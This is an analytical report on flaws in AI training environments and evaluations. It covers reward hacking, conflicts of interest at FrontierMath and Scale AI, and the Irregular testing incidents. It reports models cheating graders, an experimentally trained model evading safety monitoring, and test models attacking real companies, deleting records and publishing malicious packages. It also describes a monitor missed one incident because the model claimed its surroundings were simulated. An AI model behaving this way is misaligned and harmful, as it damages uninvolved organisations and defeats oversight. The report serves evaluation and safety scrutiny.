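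A success also doesn't prove that a task is sound. If the accountant uploaded the wrong file, nobody can solve her task, but a model might still get full marks by overwriting the file the grader reads. If it does this in 2% of its attempts, the task will have the same success rate as a hard task that works. Someone has to check how the model succeeded, especially on hard tasks, where a few cheats can account for all the successes.

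Looking for reward hacking is the slowest part of the process. Models have searched the internet for the solution to a task, and in programming tasks they have looked at later versions of the project, in which the developers had already fixed the bug. The builder can delete those versions and run the model again, but the model may then find another shortcut. One founder said it takes "many many iterations". The people Barber and Denain consulted still ranked resistance to reward hacking as the most important mark of quality, even though models had become less prone to it over the previous year.

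Graders can also be too strict. Kourabi and Patel describe an automatic check used to build SWE-rebench, a large collection of programming tasks taken from public code. The project's own tests must fail before the developers' fix and pass after it, and the fix must not break anything that worked before. Only 21,336 of about 450,000 candidates passed this and the earlier filters. The check confirms that the grader accepts the known solution, but an equally good solution might still fail, for example because a test looks for a function name that the instructions never mention.

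SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming benchmark, had faults that earlier human checks missed. Huxiu reports that OpenAI stopped using it after finding substantial problems in 82 of the 138 tasks it audited (59.4%). The share may be lower among the unaudited tasks, since auditors often start with suspicious ones. Still, many researchers had studied this public benchmark for years, and a set of tasks that one start-up sells to one lab gets far less scrutiny.

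Quality also tends to fall as orders grow. Founders told Barber and Denain that finding experts was easier than managing them and checking their work, including making sure they don't use chatbots. One lab researcher complained of many useless environments built around buggy, AI-written copies of websites. Z Finance describes deliberate deception by suppliers, who subcontract a 5-million-yuan order several times until the people doing the work get 1.5 to 3 yuan per item. The supplier prepares the first 5% carefully and pads out the rest. A buyer who inspects only the first delivery will miss the padding, but checking a small random sample from the whole order would almost certainly reveal it.

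Chinese labs have responded by training a model with and without each supplier's data, comparing the results and blacklisting suppliers whose data does not help. This exposes useless data, but an environment that teaches cheating will look like one of the best if the same tricks also work on the benchmark the lab uses for comparison.

### What a faulty task costs

A lab that buys a faulty task also wastes the computing used to train on it. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, estimated this cost at $2,400 per task. They forecast that within a year a single attempt would produce about 500,000 tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. At $15 per million tokens, xAI's price for Grok 4 at the time, one attempt costs $7.50. The estimate is based on 64 attempts per training run, which cost $480, and five runs per task.

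If a lab buys 1,000 tasks at $1,000 each and 10% are faulty, it has wasted $100,000. If it trains on the faulty tasks before anyone notices, it also wastes about $240,000 of computing.

The three men founded Mechanize, which sells expensive tasks, so they benefit if labs believe that cheap ones are a false economy. Their result also depends heavily on the price of an attempt. They used the price xAI charged its customers, reasoning that a lab could otherwise sell the same computing. If spare computing costs the lab only $1 per attempt, the total per task falls to $320, and the computing wasted on 100 bad tasks falls to $32,000.

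If the lab can't return bad tasks, finding them all before training saves at most the $240,000, or $240 for each of the 1,000 tasks, so paying $400 for a blind solve of every task would cost more than it saved. On money alone, the lab should run cheap automatic checks on every task and send only the doubtful ones to a person. But this calculation leaves out the harm that some faulty tasks do beyond being useless.

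### Anthropic's month-long freeze

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that environments that allow cheating, or that a model can't solve without cheating, contribute disproportionately to bad behaviour in the company's models. Anthropic published it in August, after its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during outside tests.

The first case it describes occurred in February 2026, during the training of a model called Mythos Preview. The model had begun to address notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer, after training in environments whose prompts did mention one. It had also learned to earn a reward meant for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. Anthropic discarded three days of training, returned to a version of the model from before these habits appeared, and changed the environments.

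By spring, Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could vet them. Automated monitors reviewed every environment, but a person had to judge each warning, and staff could not filter or fix faults as quickly as they appeared. The company also discovered that it had accidentally trained on the model's written reasoning in some runs, a mistake that may teach a model to hide what it is doing. In April it stopped all changes to its training environments for about a month. Engineers rebuilt the underlying software and the review process, while the people responsible for each environment tested and repaired it. Every repaired environment had to pass a new certification before Anthropic trained on it again.

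During the freeze, Anthropic flagged more than 10% of the environments it was using for faults that included reward hacking, broken tasks and incorrect settings. It gave no breakdown, so the share that taught models to cheat may be much smaller than 10%. It also did not say how many of the flagged environments it had bought, so the figure is not a defect rate for vendors. Anthropic asked the owners to fix environments "they'd built", which suggests that many came from its own teams. Its environments had these faults even though it had more staff, computing power and access to its own models than any start-up with 20 employees.

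Some faulty environments stayed in training longer than they should have because human reviewers dismissed the monitors' correct warnings as false alarms. Anthropic has since been tightening the rules for dismissing a warning and trying to make its monitors more precise. Both changes are necessary, because reviewers who see many false alarms tend to expect the next warning to be false too. The company now asks outside cybersecurity testers to confirm that a challenge is solvable before they run it, since a model given an impossible task is more likely to look for a way around the rules.

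### A model trained on 80 faulty environments

Anthropic trained a model on 80 such environments to find out what they could do to it. All were real training environments in which a model had cheated during at least one real run or reviewers had found that cheating was possible. *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (Qi, Wright and colleagues, 2026) calls the resulting model Hacker-Opus because it was about the size of Anthropic's large Opus models.

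The researchers then put Hacker-Opus in simulated cybersecurity tests, some based on that summer's real incidents. A second AI model invented the response to every command, so no real systems were at risk. In one test, the researchers told Hacker-Opus that it had access to the real internet and that nothing outside the exercise was a permitted target. It attacked another organisation's systems anyway, after describing them as real. In another test, it stole passwords and tried to take over the grader. It also gave advice on building biological weapons when it expected a grader to reward that, and it repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring to cheat on a task.

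The same model had made no unauthorised attacks before this training, and Anthropic's public models misbehaved less in the same cybersecurity simulations. This is good evidence that training on the 80 environments caused the change, though a comparison with a model trained for as long on repaired copies would show more clearly how much of it came from the faults. The experiment used only environments that Anthropic knew to be hackable. A real training run in which a few per cent of environments have loopholes might have a much weaker effect, or no measurable one.

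Other experiments on whether cheating in training leads to worse behaviour have had mixed results. Anthropic reported in 2025 that models which learned to cheat on programming tasks went on to misbehave in unrelated ways. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute repeated that work with public code, and the title of their report, *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* by Golechha, Black and Bloom, suggests a more limited effect. *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment* describes a model that learned to cheat through reinforcement learning without becoming severely misaligned. Cheating in training evidently can lead to worse behaviour, but whether it does seems to depend on the model and the rest of its training. Anthropic's 2025 work also identified partial remedies, including more varied safety training and telling the model during training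 that exploiting the grader is acceptable, so it doesn't learn to associate high scores with breaking rules.

Hacker-Opus would have been difficult for an outside evaluator to catch. It behaved well when there was no obvious grader, and the researchers found no sign that it tried to preserve itself or sabotage research. One of them wrote that it was very hard to tell from normal behavioural tests that anything was wrong. An evaluator would have had a better chance of choosing the right test if they had known that the model was trained in 80 environments that rewarded cheating, but only the lab could have told them.

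## When a lab funds or part-owns the evaluator: FrontierMath and Scale AI

In 2024 OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, received most of the answers, and then announced a high score on it. In 2025 Meta bought 49% of Scale AI, a vendor that sold training data to Meta's competitors and published rankings of their models. Both deals created conflicts of interest, and enough of their terms became public to judge how well the remedies worked.

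The FrontierMath benchmark measures mathematical ability rather than safety. But the terms of its funding are public in unusual detail, and a lab could buy a safety test on the same terms.

### A benchmark that OpenAI owns

Epoch AI, the nonprofit research group that also studied the market for environments, ran FrontierMath. Professional mathematicians wrote the problems, and most remain unpublished. A typical problem takes a specialist hours to solve, and the hardest take days. A model submits its answer as a short program, and software compares the result with an answer key.

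The investor Nat Friedman funded a pilot. Epoch then approached several possible funders, and OpenAI agreed to pay for 300 problems. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* sets out the main terms:

- OpenAI owns the problems and can see the questions and solutions, except for 50 problems whose solutions Epoch keeps.
- Epoch can test any company's models on the problems and publish the scores.
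- Epoch needs OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else.
- Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to reveal publicly that OpenAI was involved.

Before announcing FrontierMath in November 2024, Epoch asked for permission to name OpenAI. It got permission only shortly before December 20, when OpenAI announced its o3 model and a FrontierMath score of about 25%. That day, Epoch thanked OpenAI in a new version of its paper but did not say that OpenAI owned the problems and had the solutions. Epoch confirmed this in January 2025, after *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, complained that many of the problem writers had not known who was paying.

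To keep the questions confidential, Epoch had asked these contractors to sign NDAs and not to discuss the problems by email or in online editors. The post's author believed that most of them therefore expected no AI company to see the answers. Some commenters thought the contractors had hoped to help warn the public about dangerous abilities, and would not have wanted to help a lab develop them. Like Mercor's freelancers, the contractors did not know which lab they were helping.

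Tamay Besiroglu, then at Epoch and later a co-founder of Mechanize, apologised beneath the post. "Our mathematicians deserved to know who might have access to their work," he wrote. He said the contract had barred Epoch from disclosing who the funder was and how much of the data it could see, and that Epoch had told some mathematicians about lab funding without identifying the lab. Epoch later stated that the contract did not stop it from telling contributors that an AI company was paying. The two accounts are consistent if Epoch could mention a sponsor but not name it. In that case, the contract would explain why contributors were not told the funder was OpenAI, but Epoch alone would be responsible for not telling some of them that a lab was paying.

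OpenAI also agreed not to train on the problems, but only verbally. Several readers urged Epoch to get the promise in writing. One contributor doubted that this would help much, because outsiders couldn't easily check whether OpenAI kept its word, and a lab can train on data without noticing. A written promise would still have supported a stronger legal claim against OpenAI if a whistleblower revealed a breach.

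At first, Epoch could not check OpenAI's score either. It had no part in OpenAI's tests of o3, and the problems it planned to withhold were not ready. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, said he personally believed the score but that Epoch could not vouch for it. When Epoch tested a smaller model, o3-mini, the model scored 11%. Glazer noted that OpenAI's announcements of o3 and o3-mini each included two scores, one of 10% or less and one of at least 25%, and that Epoch did not know what the higher scores meant.

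Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* gives several explanations for such differences that don't involve training on the answers. OpenAI may have given its models better tools or more computing time, and it used an earlier set of 180 problems, whereas Epoch used 290. But someone who saw only the 25% score in December 2024 could not have known that OpenAI, which reported it, also had the answers.

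### What a held-out set can prove

A held-out set is a group of test questions that the evaluator keeps from the lab. If the lab trains a model on the answers to the other questions, the model should score much higher on those than on the held-out ones.

FrontierMath has three easier tiers and a Tier 4 of research-level problems, which Epoch AI added later. By early 2026 OpenAI had all 290 private problems in the easier tiers and the solutions to 237 of them. In Tier 4 it had 28 of the 48 private problems, with solutions, while Epoch kept the other 20 to itself. Epoch's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* and *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* report two OpenAI models' results on each part.

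| Model and problems | Solved when OpenAI had the solutions | Solved when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 18% (5 of 28) | 50% (10 of 20) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 25% | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 52% | 42% |

On Tier 4, both models did better on the problems OpenAI had never seen, the opposite of what training on the answers would produce. On the easier tiers, GPT-5.4 Pro did better on the problems for which OpenAI had the solutions, but Epoch reports that neither this difference nor the model's Tier 4 difference is statistically significant.

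These results are good evidence that OpenAI's models had not memorised the answers on a large scale, but they don't rule out a smaller advantage. With only 53 held-out solutions in the easier tiers, the 95% interval for GPT-5.4 Pro's ten-point gap runs from about −4 to +25 points, which is consistent with no advantage or with one of 20 points.

The two parts may also differ in difficulty. If the 20 held-out problems in Tier 4 are easier, that could hide a benefit from having seen the other 28. Epoch could check this by testing models from Google or Anthropic, which have had access to neither part. If those models also do much better on the 20, those problems are probably easier, and OpenAI's advantage is better measured by comparing the gap between its models' scores on the two parts with the gap for the other labs' models.

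In *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, the economist Paul Romer recalled that Glazer originally planned to test o3 on problems that nobody at OpenAI had seen. For the 53 held-out problems in the easier tiers, Epoch withholds only the solutions, so OpenAI could in principle pay mathematicians to solve them, although there is no evidence that it has. Tier 4's held-out problems don't have this weakness.

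Even a perfect held-out set can't show how much a lab gains from knowing a test's style. Suppose a lab reads 237 solutions, notices which techniques come up most often, and buys 2,000 new practice problems that use them. Its model's score might rise from 40% to 55% on the problems the lab has seen, and by as much on the held-out problems, which resemble them. Comparing the two sets of scores would show no gap, because the lab would not have trained on any FrontierMath problems. A competitor could also buy practice problems, but would have only FrontierMath's few public examples to imitate.

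A lab can also use a test to guide its research. Commenters on the LessWrong post pointed out that a lab can learn how good its finished model is from an outside evaluator's score, but with its own copy of the test it can score many small experimental models and keep the methods that work best. This makes the final model better at mathematics in general, so it also raises both scores. OpenAI researcher Nat McAleese said the company had not used FrontierMath to guide the development of o1 or o3 at all, but outsiders can't verify that.

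Such access to a mathematics benchmark mainly gives one lab a head start, but a lab with the same access to a safety test could keep adjusting its model until the model passed. The score would then be as misleading as one from a leaked test.

### Later changes at Epoch

Epoch promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they took part, and to disclose both publicly. It now mentions OpenAI's funding on the benchmark's pages. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists its work for labs but not the prices, and may leave out contracts below $30,000. Most of Epoch's money comes from donors. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, gave it $22.7 million in October 2026, so losing a lab's business would probably hurt Epoch less than it would a commercial vendor. Epoch also discloses that it invests some of its funds in AI and semiconductor stocks.

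A lab can pay for a test without controlling what the evaluator publishes. Under another contract, xAI paid Epoch to test Grok 4 in 2025. Epoch signed no NDA, kept full editorial independence, and published the model's score of 2% on FrontierMath Tier 4.

Google let Epoch test its AI co-mathematician, a system built on Gemini, without the developers seeing the problems. According to *AI co-mathematician* (2026), Epoch's staff typed in the problems and collected the answers themselves, and the system solved 23 of 48. Keeping the problems from the developers is a stronger safeguard than a promise not to train on them, though if the system ran on Google's servers, Epoch still had to trust Google not to look. Epoch avoided that risk with the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.2 by running it on another company's servers.

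None of these measures ensured that the answer key was right. Epoch AI knew of uncorrected errors in 2% of the problems and had used 10% as a cautious estimate of the error rate. In 2026, an AI-assisted review found errors in 42%. Epoch's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12. Epoch lists the review among its work for OpenAI, which still has exclusive access to part of the benchmark.

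Scores rose after the corrections, but the models' rankings changed little. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led in June 2026, with 87% on the easier tiers and 88% on Tier 4. Anthropic had no access to the private problems, so OpenAI's access was evidently not enough to keep OpenAI ahead.

The errors in the answer key could also help detect cheating. A model that gives the same wrong answer as the key has probably seen the key, unless it made the same mistake as the problem's author.

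Some of Epoch's newer benchmarks have no answer key to share because they use questions that mathematicians have not solved. Software checks any solution a model finds. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduces 68 such questions, written in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. A correct proof would be a real achievement even if the lab had studied the questions beforehand. This approach is hard to use in safety testing because no program can check with the same certainty whether a model's advice would help someone build a weapon.

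### Meta buys 49% of Scale

After Meta bought shares in Scale in June 2025, the labs that bought Scale's data feared that Meta, a competitor, would learn what they were working on.

Meta paid $14.3 billion for its stake in Scale, according to Fortune (2025). Scale's founder and chief executive, Alexandr Wang, left with a small group of employees to lead Meta's AI work, but stayed on the board of Scale, which served Meta's rivals. The shares carry no votes, according to Axios' *Meta finalizes $15 billion deal for Scale AI stake* (2025), but Meta still gains if Scale's value rises.

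Labs often gave Scale confidential data and prototypes so that its workers could produce the right training material. Five sources told Reuters that Meta's competitors feared Meta would learn about their research plans. If a lab suddenly asks for 10,000 expert answers about protein chemistry, a competitor can guess from the subject alone what the lab's next model is for.

Google was Scale's largest customer, and Reuters' *Exclusive-Google, Scale AI's largest customer, plans split after Meta deal, sources say* (2025) reports that Google planned to leave. It had spent about $150 million with Scale in 2024, 17% of Scale's revenue, and had planned to spend about $200 million in 2025. Microsoft was also pulling back, and xAI wanted to leave. Google had been looking for additional vendors for more than a year, but within days of the news about Meta it decided to move all its key contracts.

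OpenAI's departure is weaker evidence that the deal drove customers away. Its chief financial officer said just after the announcement that OpenAI would keep working with Scale. Days later, a spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI was phasing Scale out. *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup's Meta deal* (Metz, 2025) reports the spokesperson as saying that this had started before Meta's investment, because OpenAI needed more specialised data. Scale had supplied only a small fraction of OpenAI's data.

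Reuters' sources described a fear that Meta would learn secrets, but no known leak. Scale's competitors had good reason to encourage that fear. Handshake's chief executive said demand had tripled overnight, and Turing's said neutrality had become essential for companies like his. OpenAI was already relying more on newer vendors such as Mercor, which had no such tie to a rival lab but had a breach nine months later.

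### Scale's promises of separation

Scale responded within a week. Lennon and Levinson (2025), in *What Meta's Investment Means for Our Customers, Partners, and Contributors*, promised that Meta would get no access to Scale's internal systems or customers' confidential information. They said Scale kept each customer's data separate. They also said Wang would have no role in daily management and would withdraw from board matters that created a conflict of interest. In July, Scale's interim chief executive, Jason Droege, told Bloomberg (*Scale AI CEO Stresses Startup's Independence After Meta Deal*, 2025) that Meta, a customer since 2019, had no preferential access.

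Customers could check some of this. Scale cited outside security certifications, and an auditor can examine whether each customer's data is kept separate. But an auditor can't easily find out what a director mentions to a colleague at Meta. Withdrawing from a discussion works only if someone first recognises the conflict. For example, a board paper might report that revenue from biology projects had doubled without naming a customer, and a director who knew the market could guess which lab was responsible.

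The employees who moved to Meta posed a similar problem. Confidentiality agreements may have bound them, but they still knew about other labs' projects. Lennon and Levinson do not mention these employees.

Scale has since moved away from its data business. About a month after the deal, it cut roughly 14% of its workforce. In August 2026, Francis deSouza, formerly of Google Cloud, became chief executive. *Scale AI names ex-Google Cloud COO Francis deSouza as CEO* (Dina, 2026) reports that Scale's applications for businesses were on track to overtake its data business within 18 months.

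In December 2026 Scale dismissed dozens of people from the team that produces data for leading labs, according to *Meta-Backed Scale AI Cuts Dozens of Frontier Data Jobs in Fresh Restructuring* (Faisal, 2026). Scale said it was still investing in that business. Faisal lists OpenAI and Google among the labs the team serves, which is hard to reconcile with reports that both were leaving Scale in 2025. They may have returned for some projects, or the description may be out of date.

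### An evaluator with a lab as part-owner

Scale also evaluates models. Its research group, SEAL, publishes rankings based partly on private questions, and Scale created the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam with the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. In February 2025 Scale announced that the US AI Safety Institute had chosen it as its first approved outside evaluator. Scale and the institute planned to develop tests together, and labs that used the tests could choose whether to share their results with the government.

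Four months later, nearly half of Scale belonged to one of the labs whose models it ranked. It is unclear how much testing Scale did under the government arrangement, or whether the arrangement continued after the sale.

Like Surge and Gray Swan, Scale has a reason not to embarrass a company it depends on, in this case its largest shareholder, Meta. Lennon and Levinson promised to protect customers' data but did not mention the rankings. Keeping Meta out of Scale's systems would prevent Meta from seeing private test questions, but Scale's own staff could still choose questions that suited Meta's models.

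Private questions also make the rankings harder to check, because outsiders can't repeat the tests, but they can compare Scale's rankings with those of other testers. If Meta's models started to do better on Scale's tests than elsewhere after June 2025, that would be a reason for suspicion, although the tests might measure different abilities.

| Conflict | Remedy tried | What outsiders can check |
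|---|---|---|
| OpenAI had early access to FrontierMath | Verbal promise not to train; held-out problems | Scores on both parts, as reported by Epoch, but not how OpenAI used the problems |
| Meta could learn rivals' plans through Scale | Separate data; limits on Wang's role | Security certifications, but not private conversations |
| An evaluator could gain from a lab's good result | At Epoch, disclosure and freedom to publish; at Scale, no specific remedy announced for its rankings | Epoch's list of funders; whether other testers' results agree |

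The held-out set gives outsiders more evidence than the other remedies do. They could probably have told from the scores if OpenAI had trained on all of FrontierMath's solutions, but no published number would help them detect whether Wang had told a colleague at Meta about a Google project.

Google could protect itself by switching suppliers, even without knowing whether Scale's safeguards worked. But people who rely on Scale's rankings can't find out whether the rankings are fair by going elsewhere. Scale could help them by giving its private questions to an organisation with no ties to a lab and letting it retest some of the models.

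## One testing firm, three labs: the Irregular incidents

Irregular is a security company that tests how well AI models can hack, and labs use its tests before releasing a model. Between January and July 2026, models in these tests broke into the systems of real organisations because test machines that should have been offline were connected to the internet. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reported incidents in July and August, and Google, a fourth lab, confirmed its own in September.

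The worry about FrontierMath and Scale was that someone might gain from a biased result or a leaked secret, but nobody gained from the open connection at Irregular. A lab and its supplier misunderstood each other about how a test was set up, neither checked, and the mistake harmed organisations that had nothing to do with the test.

### Capture the flag without safeguards

The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, a format that human hackers also use for training and competitions. The tester hides secret information, called the flag, on a machine in a private network and asks the model to break in and retrieve it. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the exercise doesn't prescribe a method, so the model has to find its own.

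Labs switch off some safeguards for these tests to learn what a model could do for someone who got past them. Public models come with classifiers that block requests for help with hacking, and a test with the classifiers on would mostly measure the classifiers. Anthropic's models kept their safety training during the tests, which teaches them to avoid doing harm, but no separate filter would stop them if they tried.

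Irregular builds imitation companies for the models to attack. Its August 2026 post, *Addressing Recent Incidents*, describes a scenario in which the model helps a malicious employee of a medium-sized company get into a database. The model has to explore the company's network, find and use private keys, extract the data and try to avoid detection. A typical assessment involves thousands of such simulations, on the model due for release and at least one other for comparison. Irregular usually has 48 to 72 hours to finish.

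Irregular's *The Next Generation of Cyber Evaluations* names OpenAI and Anthropic as labs that use its tests to judge their models' hacking abilities. The labs seem to have divided the work with Irregular differently. OpenAI and Google describe Irregular as running the tests. Anthropic says that before a release it regularly ran tests that Irregular had built, using its own prompt. In that prompt, Anthropic told the model it had no internet access, but the machines described there were part of Irregular's environment.

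### Undetected from January to July

The table's entry on Meta's incident comes from EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access*, and the entry on Google's comes from Sabin's (2026) *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*. The other entries come from Anthropic and OpenAI.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| January | An early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 breaks into outside systems |
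| April | The earliest of the incidents that Anthropic will report in July |
| May | Google's Gemini breaks into three companies' systems |
| Early July | Meta's unreleased Muse Spark 1.1 breaks into a website and changes its database |
| July 23–24 | Anthropic searches its records, stops its hacking tests and finds three incidents |
| July 27 | Anthropic tells Irregular and starts contacting the affected organisations |
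| July 29 | Irregular tells OpenAI about an incident involving OpenAI's models |
| July 30 | Anthropic publishes its first report |
| August 4 | OpenAI publishes its own; Meta confirms an incident the same week |
| September 9 | Anthropic reports the January incident |
| September 18 | Google confirms its three incidents |

Anthropic began its search because OpenAI had disclosed on July 21 that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI describes that incident as separate from the one at Irregular, though some reports have wrongly placed it there. Martin (2026), in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, explains that the models in the Hugging Face case broke out of a sealed test environment, whereas at Irregular the way out was already open.

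In the most damaging of the three incidents that Anthropic found in July, Irregular had invented a company for the model to attack, but a real company's website had the same name. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the simulated target, found the real company online and attacked that instead. It collected passwords and got into a database with several hundred rows of real data. In September, Anthropic added that the model had also deleted records.

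In another exercise, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package to a public package repository, where it stayed for about an hour. Fifteen real systems installed it. One belonged to a security company that scans new packages for malware, and the model used credentials from that system to get into the company's database. In a third exercise, an unnamed research model scanned about 9,000 targets on the internet and broke into one company's application. Apart from the work Mythos 5 did to publish its package, the methods were basic, such as trying weak passwords.

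In Google's and OpenAI's incidents, a fictional company's name also matched a real one. Irregular says that several customers' models attacked the same real website, so adding up the labs' reports could count some victims more than once. Two or three labs' models may have attacked the same organisation without the organisation knowing it.

The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by July 30 had not noticed the intrusions. Anthropic found all three incidents within a day of starting to look. The evidence had been in its records, in one case since April, but nobody had had a reason to read it. Anthropic runs these tests before a release, so the Mythos 5 run was a warning about that model's behaviour, but Anthropic had already published the model's system card by the time anyone saw the warning.

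Disclosure was slow too. The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) reports that Google learned of its incidents at the end of July and thought it didn't have to make them public. Google confirmed them only after The Wall Street Journal found out. On August 7, Irregular declined to tell Martin whether the fault had affected other customers. But its spokesperson later told Sabin that it had notified all the relevant labs in late July, so it already knew about Google's incidents when it declined to answer Martin.

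Irregular's August post is also misleading on this point. The company wrote that it had waited for "public comments from all relevant customers", though Google had not yet made any. Confidentiality terms may have prevented Irregular from naming Google. If so, the public could learn about a break-in only if the lab whose model was responsible chose to announce it or a journalist reported it.

### Why a sample would have missed it

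Before July, Anthropic monitored some high-risk tests as they ran. Anthropic admits that for the rest, it generally ran automated checks on only a sample of transcripts after the tests ended. A random sample works well for finding common faults, such as padding in a large order of training data.

Random sampling works badly for rare faults. Anthropic eventually found seven runs in which a model had attacked real systems. A random 1% sample of all its runs would have had about a 7% chance (1 − 0.99^7) of including at least one of the seven, and a 10% sample would have had about a 52% chance (1 − 0.9^7). Anthropic would have had to review about 35% of its runs to have a 95% chance of catching at least one.

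Catching one bad run is also much easier than catching every incident. Four of the seven runs attacked the same company, so a sample would be more likely to include that incident than any other. A 10% sample has a one in ten chance of including the Mythos 5 run, and about one chance in 2,900 of including a run from each of the four incidents.

Even then, the reviewer has to recognise the fault. Anthropic later tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after a run. They missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitors treated this as true. Irregular also notes that every log of a hacking test is full of attacks, so ordinary security software flags attacks that are part of the test along with those that aren't. The harmful actions usually came late in a simulation, often after hundreds of steps.

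Anthropic's first search, in July, covered all 141,006 runs in which staff believed Claude could have reached the internet, rather than a sample, and found three incidents across six runs. The company was in a hurry to disclose what it had and relied on AI agents for the search. The agents overlooked a batch of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Staff came across that batch in August while preparing records for METR, a nonprofit evaluator that had agreed to investigate, and found the January incident in it. A bigger sample would not have prevented this mistake, because the missing runs were never on the list of runs to search.

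Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including records from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. It first filtered them for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, that matched. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

The search is fairly reassuring about Anthropic's own records. It picked out all four known incidents, although its designers already knew what those looked like, which makes this a weaker test of the method. Six runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500, is a more meaningful rate of misbehavior than one based on all 481 million transcripts, since most of those had nothing to do with attacking a network. That rate fits Irregular's estimate of fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations.

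### Irregular's account and Anthropic's

| | Irregular | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Scenarios involved | One | A different one in each of the three incidents reported in July |
| What went wrong | A company name that matched a real one through "human oversight", and internet access that nobody intended | A misunderstanding with Irregular that left machines connected |
| The model's instructions | The target's name and its addresses inside the test network | A statement that there was no internet access, with no limits on where to look for the flag |
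| The models' behaviour | Nothing notable about any particular model | In July, mostly a result of the faulty set-up; in September, biased reasoning and recklessness |

Irregular uses "human oversight" to mean that a person made a mistake. The company normally checks that an invented name doesn't belong to anyone, but this time it missed an obscure website.

The two firms' accounts of the instructions are compatible, because telling a model where the target is doesn't forbid it from looking elsewhere. Their accounts of the number of scenarios are harder to reconcile. Irregular traces the issue to a single scenario and describes all the later disclosures as the same underlying issue. The matching name explains the attacks by Opus 4.7, but not the booby-trapped package or the scan of 9,000 targets, which happened in other scenarios. Irregular says almost nothing about those two in its post.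 If the underlying issue was the open connection, Irregular is right that the incidents share a cause, but the fault was then in at least three of its scenarios rather than one.

A company can fix one badly named scenario by withdrawing it, but if its test machines can reach the internet in several scenarios, it has to check all of them. Irregular seems to have understood this, despite what its post implied. A person familiar with the matter told Semafor that the company had cut off internet access for every model it tests until it has a new process for containing them.

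### Who was supposed to close the connection

Unclear responsibility is probably the main reason the internet connection stayed open. A source told Sabin that the labs and Irregular had not fully agreed on procedures for these tests, which typically had internet access. If Irregular's machines were normally online, someone had to take them offline for a sealed test, and each side could easily have assumed this had been done. That would explain why the same fault affected four labs over half a year, whereas one engineer's slip would not. Dan Lahav, Irregular's chief executive, gave a compatible account in November. According to EconoTimes, which cites Bloomberg, he said that the isolation controls had not been configured for the tests and that Irregular fixed this the same day.

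Either company could have found the fault in a few minutes by trying to open a public website from a test machine. Anthropic concedes that it and Irregular could both have checked the connections beforehand, watched the logs during the tests and reviewed the transcripts more thoroughly afterwards. It says it is making repairs as if it were solely responsible. That is a good attitude for an engineering team, but it doesn't establish which company had agreed to do what. The contract, which is not public, would presumably settle this.

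Lahav also blamed time pressure. The runs in Anthropic's four incidents each took 10 to 34 hours of active work. In a 48-hour assessment, a 34-hour run leaves 14 hours for setting up the test, reading the results and reporting to the lab. Nobody can read thousands of long transcripts in that time. The deadline explains why nobody caught a bad run that week, but not why the connection was still open in July, months after the January assessment ended.

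Irregular's argument for realistic testing is less relevant to these incidents than the company suggests in its post. It says that controlled internet access is sometimes critical because real attackers use the internet, so a sealed test may underestimate what a model could do for a criminal. That is a good reason to put some tests online, but Anthropic and OpenAI both told their models that they had no internet access, so nobody had chosen realism over safety in these tests. Matthew Mittelsteadt, a security expert at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, told Semafor that sealing off the internet was a matter of "basic control measures".

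Because the labs used the same supplier, one company's fault exposed several competitors at once, as in the break-in at Mercor. Sharing a supplier also meant that one lab's discovery could warn the others. Anthropic told Irregular on July 27, and OpenAI heard about its own incident two days later. If each lab had used a different tester, Anthropic's discovery would have given OpenAI a reason to check its supplier but no direct evidence of a problem there.

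The victim organisations had the strongest claim to an explanation, but they had no contract with anyone involved. Martin asked Irregular and the three labs then known to be affected whether any victims were considering legal action and whether the police had been in touch, but none of them answered.

### The models' part in it

Irregular estimates that models stayed inside the simulation in more than 9,999 of every 10,000 advanced runs, so an open connection alone wasn't enough to cause an attack.

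In July, Anthropic judged that its incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models. Claude had been told in the prompt that everything was simulated, and in its written reasoning it mostly described the real systems it found as part of the exercise. In September, Anthropic withdrew that judgement, saying it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude wrote.

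Anthropic had meanwhile run experiments on the transcripts. In one, researchers took each output that Mythos 5 had received from the systems it was exploring and showed it to a separate copy of the model. The copies judged 79% of the outputs likely to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly identified evidence as real in about 1% of its actions. It could evidently recognise a real system but rarely did so during the task.

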